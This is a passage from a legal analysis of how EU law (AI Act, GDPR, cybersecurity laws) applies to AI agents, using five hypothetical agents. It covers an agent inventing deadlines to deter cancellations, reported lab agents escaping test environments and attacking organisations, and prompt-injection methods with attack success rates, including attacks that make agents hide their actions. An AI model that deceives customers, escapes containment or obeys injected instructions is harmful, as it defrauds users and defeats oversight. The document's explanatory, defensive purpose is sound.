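Most of what the five test agents do falls outside the high-risk category, but some of the AI Act still applies to them. It bans certain kinds of manipulation, requires agents to identify themselves as AI, and calls on companies to support staff training. It also imposes duties on the developers of the models that agents run on.

### Manipulation and exploitation

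Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover providers and deployers, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

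The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant harm". Recital 29 refers to sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. Losing a €38 refund would not normally qualify, while losing one's life savings would.

An agent's mistake usually falls outside both bans. If agent A misreads an invoice and cuts off a household's internet, the harm may be serious, but the agent has not manipulated anyone. If it wrongly tells a customer that she can leave her contract for free, she may make a decision that costs her €300, but a wrong answer is not a purposefully deceptive technique, and €300 may not be significant harm.

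An agent that learns to mislead people is harder to judge. Suppose a phone company rewards its agent for every customer it talks out of cancelling, and the agent starts to invent deadlines and exit fees. The ban can apply even if the company never meant this to happen, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and Recital 29 does not require an intention to cause harm. The company's claim that it didn't intend this also gets weaker once somebody there has read the transcripts. According to the European Commission, complying with these bans may require safeguards in an agent's design.

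Even then, the harm has to be significant. An agent might push expensive handset contracts on customers in arrears because they rarely compare offers. This could exploit their economic situation without deceiving them. It is an open question whether an extra €360 over two years is significant harm to such a household.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the main source on what this means. They are final, unlike the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but not binding.

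Providers do not need to tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious. The Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, and says that helpdesk chatbots do not qualify if users may mistake their replies for a person's. Agent A therefore has to tell customers that it is an AI, even though many would guess.

A spoken sentence at the start of a call is enough to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions, a banner that says "Services on this website use AI" or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough. One clear notice before the first exchange usually suffices, but the Commission expects reminders where the risk of misleading people is greater, such as in insurance and complaints handling. The agent must also identify itself as an AI whenever somebody asks.

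The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider. If the phone company rents agent A and switches off the notice, the company does not obviously breach that duty, unless it has changed the agent enough to become the provider of a new system. The company might still breach consumer law.

The bigger limitation is that Article 50(1) covers people's conversations with an agent but not the decisions it makes about them. For example, an insurer's agent could assess and refuse a hospital bill, and an employee could then check and send the refusal letter. The policyholder has no contact with the agent, so Article 50(1) does not entitle her to know that it was involved. If the agent were high-risk, the insurer would have to tell her that the agent had made or helped make the decision.

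| Situation | Does Article 50(1) require disclosure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A chats with a customer | Yes | It interacts directly with a member of the public |
| Agent A drafts a reply that an employee properly reviews and sends | No | The employee is the one dealing with the customer |
| Agent B questions somebody who has lost an account | Yes | It interacts directly, although a face check alone would not count |
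| Agent D phones a restaurant to book a table | Yes | It interacts with the person who answers |
| Agent D orders through a shop's software, and no person sees its messages | No, as regards the shop | Only machines are communicating |
| Agent E helps trained employees who know that it is an AI | No | The Commission treats this as obvious |
| Agent E restarts a server | No | It does not interact with a person |

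Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with some exceptions. The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market in August 2026 until 2 December to comply. The Commission's guidelines exclude actions such as web requests from this requirement, so providers must ensure that an agent's e-mail about a refund is marked, but not the refund itself.

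### Agents that contact other people for their user

Agent D may write to a seller, negotiate a price or ask a hotel to change a booking. The person it contacts did not choose to deal with an AI and may not expect to. Paragraph 31 of the Article 50 guidelines covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or conclude contracts, and make purchases.

The European Commission says that such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The second requirement is useful to a hotel that needs to know whose booking it is changing, but Article 50(1) does not clearly support it, since that provision only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could challenge the second requirement, although an agent that concluded contracts without naming its user would cause other legal problems.

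A provider often can't predict whom its agent will contact. If the provider can't reliably tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people directly, the Commission expects it to build the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person, including a company's representative, is reasonably likely.

The agent also has to identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. In theory, this could help a user who is about to approve a shopping basket with 72 unwanted eggs in it. But the agent only has to remind the user that it is an AI, and does not have to point out the mistake.

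### Staff training and voluntary codes

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the AI Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council explained that strict duties did not suit every kind of company and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones.

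The duty still covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk category of their system. A phone company should therefore teach the people who set agent A's refund limits what the agent tends to get wrong. A short course would probably be enough. Customers have no right to find out whether the company held one.

Penalties for breaching Article 4 depend largely on national law, because the Act's list of fines in Article 99(4) does not include it. But the Omnibus lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on that list. A large developer that sells an agent built on its own model could therefore face a fine of up to 3% of turnover for neglecting staff training, while a smaller vendor might face a much lower fine or none.

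The Act's main provision for companies that want to do more than it requires is *Article 95* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which tells the AI Office and member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Under these codes, companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. A company can write its own code, alone or with consumer groups and other interested parties. For example, it could promise to keep logs without promising to let employees reverse the agent's decisions. Article 95 sets no penalty for breaking such a promise.

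### Duties on model developers

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to firms that build systems on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The software firm that builds agent A therefore receives documentation about the model's capabilities and limits, but the phone company and its customers don't receive it under this rule.

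Article 55 places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including their autonomy and the tools they can use. A model's ability to act as an agent can therefore affect whether it is classed as having systemic risk, even though it is irrelevant to high-risk classification.

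Article 55 concerns large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence as examples. A wrongful disconnection is not on that scale, so a developer could meet every requirement of Article 55 and still supply a model that misreads phone bills.

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet its duties under the Act and show in another way that it does.

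A shop or bank doesn't take on the model developer's duties just by using an agent or connecting a model to a payment system, although a company that substantially retrains a model may take on duties for its changes. This division of duties makes sense for risks that come from the model itself, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. It works less well for agent A, because the phone company decides whether the agent can cut off a line and whether anyone checks before it does.

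### Agents that left their test environments

The first test of the systemic-risk rules concerns agents that were not in ordinary commercial use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said without naming the companies that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

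The matter had not moved beyond information requests by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of yearly sales.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 helps the Commission, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But the lawyers can reply that the exclusion applies to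 the whole Act, including Article 55.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation. These agents reached real organisations, but by escaping environments meant to contain them. The Commission's case would be stronger if the models involved were already on the market, because the exclusion would then no longer apply.

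The outcome will affect how developers contain powerful models, but not what a phone company owes a customer whose line its agent mistakenly disconnects.

### What agent A's customer gets

Suppose a customer tells the phone company that it charged her twice, and agent A wrongly refuses to refund the €38. The software firm has to make sure she knows she is talking to an AI. The phone company has to support the training of its staff, and the model's developer has to give the software firm technical information. The ban on manipulation does not help her, because the agent only misread the invoices.

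The Act does not give a phone company's customer a right to a correct answer from its agent. The company does not have to log what the agent looked up, and the Act does not give the customer a right to ask for an employee, though data protection law may in some cases. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision, but only if the decision relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III.

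Under Article 85, she can complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to believe somebody has infringed the Act, but a wrong refusal is not an infringement. If the agent had also failed to identify itself as an AI, she would have a valid complaint and the software firm could face a fine, but she still wouldn't get her €38 back. If the software firm built the agent on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that firm, while the national authority would still supervise the phone company.

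## Data protection law and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Its scope does not depend on a list of uses. Article 22 limits decisions that a machine makes alone, so it is the closest thing in EU law to a general rule on consequential actions.

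The GDPR also places its main duties on a different party, the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. For agent A, that is the phone company, which also decides whether the agent can cut off a line.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the existence of a decision, its basis solely in automated processing, and its legal or similarly significant effects as three separate conditions. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the customer never objects.

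The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. Article 22 doesn't require AI. A script that disconnects a phone line 30 days after a missed payment is outside the AI Act, but it probably makes an automated decision under the GDPR. A phone company could argue that Recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and that comparing two dates doesn't evaluate anyone. However, the article itself covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that processing without profiling counts too.

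A company may still take such a decision in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In all three cases, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. Agent A may therefore be allowed to cut off a line without asking anyone, but the customer must be able to reach an employee with the power to reconnect it, not just a second chatbot that handles appeals.

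Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. An automated decision can rest on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This affects agent C more than anything in the AI Act does, since a private insurer's agent that refuses hospital bills is not high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The insurer cannot rely on the insurance contract alone to let the agent refuse a bill because of the patient's diagnosis. The same restriction applies to agent B if it refuses to restore an account because two faces don't match.

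### Who decides when a company relies on a score

Companies often act on another firm's judgement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies these scores to its business customers. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

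The CJEU held that producing the credit score was an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU also reasoned that if the score didn't count as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation, because a bank usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate and the agency that calculated it would have no duty to.

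According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the Court settled the point by relying on the German court's description of lenders' practice. A score that a lender weighs against several other factors might not count as a decision.

The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling could apply to firms that supply agents with scores. If agent B locks every account to which an outside fraud-detection firm gives a risk score above 90, the firm may itself be taking automated decisions about the account holders, and would then need its own exception under Article 22(2). The firm has no contract with the account holders. It could argue that the platform's contract with them is enough, because Article 22(2) refers to a contract with "a data controller", but the CJEU did not decide that point.

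### Which steps of a run are decisions

An agent may take 20 steps to cut off a customer's phone line, including opening her account, reading the invoices, estimating whether she will pay, choosing to disconnect her and sending the command. Opening the account and reading the invoices change nothing for her, so those steps are not decisions. The estimate might be a decision under the SCHUFA reasoning if it determines what happens next. But when one company runs the whole process, treating the estimate as a separate decision adds little, because the company is already responsible for the disconnection and has the information to explain it. It therefore usually makes sense to treat the outcome for the customer as the decision.

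A step taken before human review can matter on its own if it already affects the customer. If the agent suspends her line for three days while an employee reviews the case, the suspension is an automated decision even if the employee then handles the case correctly.

When a clerk makes the final decision but almost always follows the agent's recommendation, the recommendation may itself count as the decision. A company could object that the CJEU stressed in SCHUFA that three separate parties were involved, whereas here the same controller employs the clerk and uses the agent. It would still have to show that the clerk genuinely reviews the recommendations.

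### Five hard examples

| Example | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A refuses a €40 refund | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Agent A cuts off a phone line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B refuses to restore an e-mail account | Yes | Yes, if the refusal lasts | Probably |
| Agent C rejects an insurance claim | Yes | Depends on the loss | Yes for major surgery, probably not for a cracked phone screen |
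| An employee clicks "approve" on 300 proposed disconnections an hour | Probably | Yes | Probably |

Refusing the €40 refund does not end the customer's right to her money, so it is hard to say that the refusal has a legal effect, and €40 is too little to affect most people significantly. But the amount is not the only factor. In an Austrian case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, the authorities treated the credit check behind the refusal as automated decision-making. The answer could change for a customer who lives on benefits or whose refunds the agent refuses every month.

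Disconnecting a customer's phone line suspends or ends the service she is entitled to under her contract, which is a legal effect. The company will rely on the contract exception. It clearly has to be able to stop serving people who don't pay, but whether it is "necessary" to do this without an employee is open to dispute.

Locking an e-mail account for ten minutes until the owner enters a code does not significantly affect the owner. Permanently locking someone out of an account they have used since 2009 almost certainly does, because it also cuts them off from services that send password links there. Recital 71 mentions the "security and reliability of a service" as a reason for automated decisions, but only where a law authorises them. Without such a law, the platform needs the contract exception or explicit consent, and must offer human intervention. Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who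 could reach only chatbots after losing her accounts, would have had a strong complaint if the GDPR had applied to her case.

In an insurance claim, the loss matters more than the type of insurance. Refusing to pay for a burst pipe that has made a flat uninhabitable affects the policyholder far more than refusing to pay for a new phone screen.

At 300 cases an hour, the employee has 12 seconds to approve or reject each disconnection. The data protection authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in 2018, require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Twelve seconds may be enough to see that a bill is 45 days overdue, but not to read a letter about a lost job. The company has to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, so it should know how often the employee overrules the agent. If she approves all 2,400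 disconnections in an eight-hour shift, the company will struggle to argue that she is making the decisions.

Human approval doesn't change a system's classification under the AI Act, but it can remove the prohibition and safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR altogether, which gives companies a reason to add a person who checks very little.

### The explanation a company owes

People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10 contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her not creditworthy. But the information the firm later gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the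 value it had given her for each factor, and scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. If it wants to protect trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

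The "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet for an agent built on a language model. If a customer asks why the agent disconnected her, the model can write a fluent answer, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the disconnection. A company is safer if it keeps a record of the agent's instructions, the data it retrieved and the commands it sent. The company could then rerun the case several times with one fact changed, such as marking the last bill as paid, and tell the customer whether the result would have been different.

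In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for giving a customer only general information about why its software had rejected their credit card application. A phone company that answers complaints about agent A with a standard paragraph risks a fine for the same reason, although the bank's case did not involve an agent.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data and privacy law that is separate from the AI Omnibus and has not become law. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position, and the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month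 cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In mid-November, an entry on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR changes as planned.

The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to an automated decision, in Article 22 of the GDPR, with a statement that companies may make such decisions only in the listed cases. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from an early Council text. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps the right and only part of the Commission's rewording. The choice between the two wordings may matter little, since the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

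The June draft keeps the Commission's change to the contract exception, which matters more. A company could rely on the exception even if a human could have taken the decision. Agent A's phone company would then no longer have to explain why no employee was involved. It would still have to show that the disconnection was necessary for the contract, and if several automated methods were equally effective, it would have to choose the least intrusive. The draft does not change the paragraph on human intervention. It predates the October agreement, so quotations of the proposed wording should come from the later text, document 14756/26.

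Another proposal in the October text would make it easier to justify processing personal data with AI. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that a new Article 88bis would automatically give companies an overriding "legitimate interest" in such processing. noyb calls this "digital expropriation". Even on this reading, the article would not by itself permit automated decisions, because legitimate interest is not one of the three exceptions in Article 22.

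### Duties that do not depend on an automated decision

The rest of the GDPR applies even if an action is too minor for Article 22 or an employee properly reviews it. In SCHUFA, the CJEU repeated that all processing of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must follow the principles in Article 5.

Of the data protection principles, accuracy most obviously concerns agents. If agent A misreads two invoices and records that a customer was charged once, the phone company holds wrong data about her, and she can have it corrected. This helps only indirectly with the refund, because the principle covers data and doesn't entitle her to a correct decision. But the company will find it hard to keep refusing the money once it has corrected the record.

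Other principles limit what data an agent may access and store. Under data minimisation, an agent that grants refunds should not be able to browse the customer's location history. Purpose limitation restricts agent C's use of a hospital bill to sell the patient a different policy. Fairness is vaguer, but it could cover an agent that secretly gives less help to customers who complain often.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the company to tell people why it uses their data and who receives it. The company must specifically mention automated decision-making only in Article 22 cases. If agent C assesses a hospital bill and an employee properly reviews the refusal, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act clearly requires the insurer to tell the patient that an AI was involved.

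She can, however, ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15, including data the insurer has generated about her. A note in which the agent flags her claim as suspicious would normally be included. But she can obtain only what the insurer has kept, and the GDPR has no logging duty as specific as the one for high-risk AI systems.

The Council's June draft would also let companies charge for or refuse an access request if they can demonstrate abusive intent. One of its examples is requesting access in order to demand compensation afterwards. A customer who requests her file to contest a disconnection has a quite different purpose, but a company might still claim that her request is abusive. Netzpolitik.org reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights, and that the European Trade Union Institute predicts in a study that the Omnibus will weaken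 workers' data protection.

### Impact assessments

Article 35 contains the main duty that applies before an agent starts work. A controller must assess the impact of its processing in advance if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. An assessment is always required for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on it. Unlike Article 22, this rule does not contain the word "solely", so an agent that predicts which customers won't pay needs an assessment even if employees carefully approve every disconnection.

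The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out measures against the risks. It could lead the phone company to cap how many lines agent A can cut in a day or to exempt households with a medical alarm. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the company has to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

The data protection impact assessment is the closest the GDPR comes to the high-risk duties in the AI Act, but it is weaker. The company does the assessment itself, normally does not have to publish the result, and doesn't have to test the agent to any technical standard. National authorities currently keep their own lists of processing that needs an assessment. The Council's June draft would replace them with a single EU list, which could settle whether common types of agent need one.

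### Agents that pass data between firms

Running an agent can involve several firms. The phone company that uses Agent A is the controller, and the software firm that operates the agent is normally a processor, which handles data only on the controller's instructions and under a written contract. The model's developer may be another processor. If the software firm uses customers' conversations to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

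These roles are designed for cases where someone chooses the recipients of the data beforehand. An agent may choose them while it is running, for example by sending a customer's address to a mapping service it found. The phone company remains responsible for its processor's use of the data, although it may learn about the transfer only afterwards. The company would do well to limit the agent to a fixed list of services, though this removes some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

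Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that a provider's basic task is to list all of its agent's external actions and data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

The firm that designs an agent often has fewer duties than the firm that uses it. The duty to build data protection into the design currently falls on controllers. The Council's June draft would extend it to processors, so a software firm would, for example, have to build an agent that can work without access to every customer's file.

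Agent D's user is shopping privately and is not a controller, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. The agent's provider is usually a controller, and so is the shop that receives the user's name and address. When the agent accepts a seller's terms, the user may be bound by a contract that a machine chose, which looks like an automated decision with legal effects under Article 22. But the user asked the agent to shop, so the provider can usually rely on its contract with the user to justify the decision. Article 22's safeguards would then let the user contest the choice with the provider, but would not require the seller to take back the goods.

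### Who is left out and how long enforcement takes

The GDPR protects natural persons. If a wholesaler's agent closes a bakery's account, a baker who trades in her own name has rights under Article 22, but a limited company doesn't, even if the closure ruins it. The GDPR also doesn't apply when no personal data are involved, for example when agent E deletes the configuration of a factory's servers. If it deletes patient records, the GDPR's rules on security and data breaches apply.

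Most of the protection in data protection law comes after the harm. People can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation, but the line stays disconnected until the company or a court acts. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the authority in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and the case then had to return to the German court. The Austrian phone customer had a court decision in her favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU explained in February 2025 what the credit firm had to tell her.

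## Cybersecurity law and agents that can be misled

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern what an agent does for the company that uses it, but an outsider can also get the agent to act for them. A fraudster who talks agent B into changing a recovery address doesn't have to break into the platform, because the agent already has permission to make the change. Four EU security laws deal with parts of this problem, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

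### How an outsider uses an agent's authority

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Agent C might read a repair invoice with instructions in white text to approve the claim and skip the fraud check. Agent D might read a product page with instructions to send the parcel to another address. An attacker could reach agent E by making a server log an error message that contains a command.

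The damage this does depends on the agent's permissions. If an agent that summarises e-mail can also send and delete it, anyone who writes to the user can try to make it do so. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, and that the limit should be enforced outside the model, by software that lets the summarising agent only read mail. For agent A, this could mean a payment system that rejects any refund above €100.

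In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" for agents that can be misled. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes action that affects people. Agent B does all three, because it reads strangers' messages, looks into accounts and changes credentials. A platform that followed the rule would have an employee approve the resets, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

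### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The security company Gray Swan ran the test, which it had created with model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The test has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through the screen, while hidden text is meant to make the agent leak data, destroy data or pay someone. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions that had worked across several models.

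The chance of a successful attack against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's models ran with the company's standard filters, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with or without extra protection. Even 0.1% is high for a company whose agent reads messages from anyone, because a fraudster can send ten thousand of them.

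The attacks in that test were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. In tests of Fable 5.1, it succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios, and in 36 when Anthropic switched on its detector for injected text. Without the detector, every successful attack was on an older model that takes over when a filter stops the newer one. Testing the newer model alone would have missed this weakness in the product. Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one, who can't practise on the exact scenario.

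Attackers can also make an agent hide what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition behind the benchmark, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 older models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing e-mail got an assistant to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Every model failed, in between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. The organisers call these figures an upper bound, since participants could see the conversation they were attacking. Concealment matters legally because most reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an attack.

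In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. If he is right, a law that required agents to be immune to it would in effect ban them. The EU's laws instead require security appropriate to the risk.

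### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks before selling it, design it to meet the Act's security requirements, keep testing it, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. This reporting duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

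The CRA covers products but not services as such. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July, explains that software is in scope if the user receives it and runs it on their side, while software that runs remotely normally is not. According to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone and a browser extension are products, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions.

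The CRA therefore covers Agent D if its user installs it as an app or browser extension, but not if the user accesses it through a website. For the installed version, the CRA also covers the part that runs on the provider's servers if the provider developed that part, or had it developed, and the app can't perform one of its functions without it. Agent E is a product if a vendor supplies it for installation on the customer's own servers, but usually not if the vendor runs it from its own cloud.

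Whether the CRA applies to Agent A depends on how the phone company offers it. The CRA does not cover the agent in a chat window on the company's website. If the company builds it into its downloadable app, the remote agent is probably part of the product. But the Commission does not count the manufacturer's internal systems, such as its customer database, as part of the product, so the CRA could apply to the agent but not to the database it accesses.

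An update can turn a product into a legally new one if it brings new or greater risks that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of updates that add interfaces outsiders can reach. Giving an agent a new tool, such as access to the user's inbox, could easily be such an update. Nannini and colleagues found that none of the 17 product-specific standards in preparation covers AI products, so manufacturers will have little technical guidance on this.

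### NIS2 and DORA

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that other laws already cover purely online services, above all NIS2 and, in finance, DORA. Both regulate organisations, so their coverage doesn't depend on whether anyone installs the agent.

NIS2 is a 2022 directive that member states implement in national law. Its annexes list sectors including energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure, online marketplaces and social networks. It normally covers an organisation in a listed sector that has at least 50 staff, or whose annual turnover and balance sheet total both exceed €10 million. It covers public telecoms providers of any size. Article 21 requires measures such as access control, staff training and checks on suppliers. Under Article 23, an organisation must send its national authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant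 incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. They must manage the risks of their IT systems, test them, report major incidents and put security terms into contracts with technology suppliers. DORA binds a software firm that rents an agent to a bank mainly through its contract with the bank, because EU supervisors directly oversee only the suppliers they designate as critical. Where DORA applies, it replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting.

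### Articles 32 and 33 of the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors of any size, even a shop with one employee, to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. The article doesn't mention AI or prompt injection, but an authority could ask why a company let an agent that reads messages from strangers open every customer's file. The Spanish "rule of 2" suggests what the authority would look for.

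Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

The European Commission's pending Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours, require notification only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and create a single entry point for reports under several laws. The Commission also proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, so a company near a NIS2 threshold should check the current national rules.

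| Agent | CRA | NIS2 | DORA | GDPR Arts. 32 and 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: telecoms support | If part of an installed app | Yes, at any size | No | Yes |
| B: account recovery | If part of an installed app | E-mail providers at any size; social networks above the threshold | No | Yes |
| C: insurance claims | If part of an installed app | No | Yes, except for very small insurers | Yes |
| D: shopping | If the user installs it | Arguably, as an online marketplace | Only if the provider is itself a financial firm | Yes |
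| E: IT operations | If the customer installs it | Depends on the customer's sector and size | If the customer is a financial firm | If the systems hold personal data |

Agent D's entry under NIS2 is uncertain because EU law defines an online marketplace as a service that lets consumers conclude distance contracts with other traders. An agent that buys from other companies' shops arguably fits that definition, although lawmakers were thinking of websites.

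### A bank hands over 2,000 accounts

Suppose a bank's recovery agent resets logins for customers who have lost their phones. Over a weekend, fraudsters send it messages that imitate the output of the bank's identity check, and the agent gives them access to 2,000 accounts. At 9:00 on Monday, the bank's security team is reasonably certain of what happened. At 13:00, the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA.

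Two thousand customers may be too few to make the incident major by numbers alone, since the threshold is 10% of the service's clients or 100,000 people. But a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses is enough if it affects critical services, and access to bank accounts surely qualifies. The bank never authorised the fraudsters, so it would have only a weak argument that nobody broke in because its own agent gave them access.

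| Deadline | Report | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:00 | Initial notification | Financial supervisor | DORA: 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of awareness |
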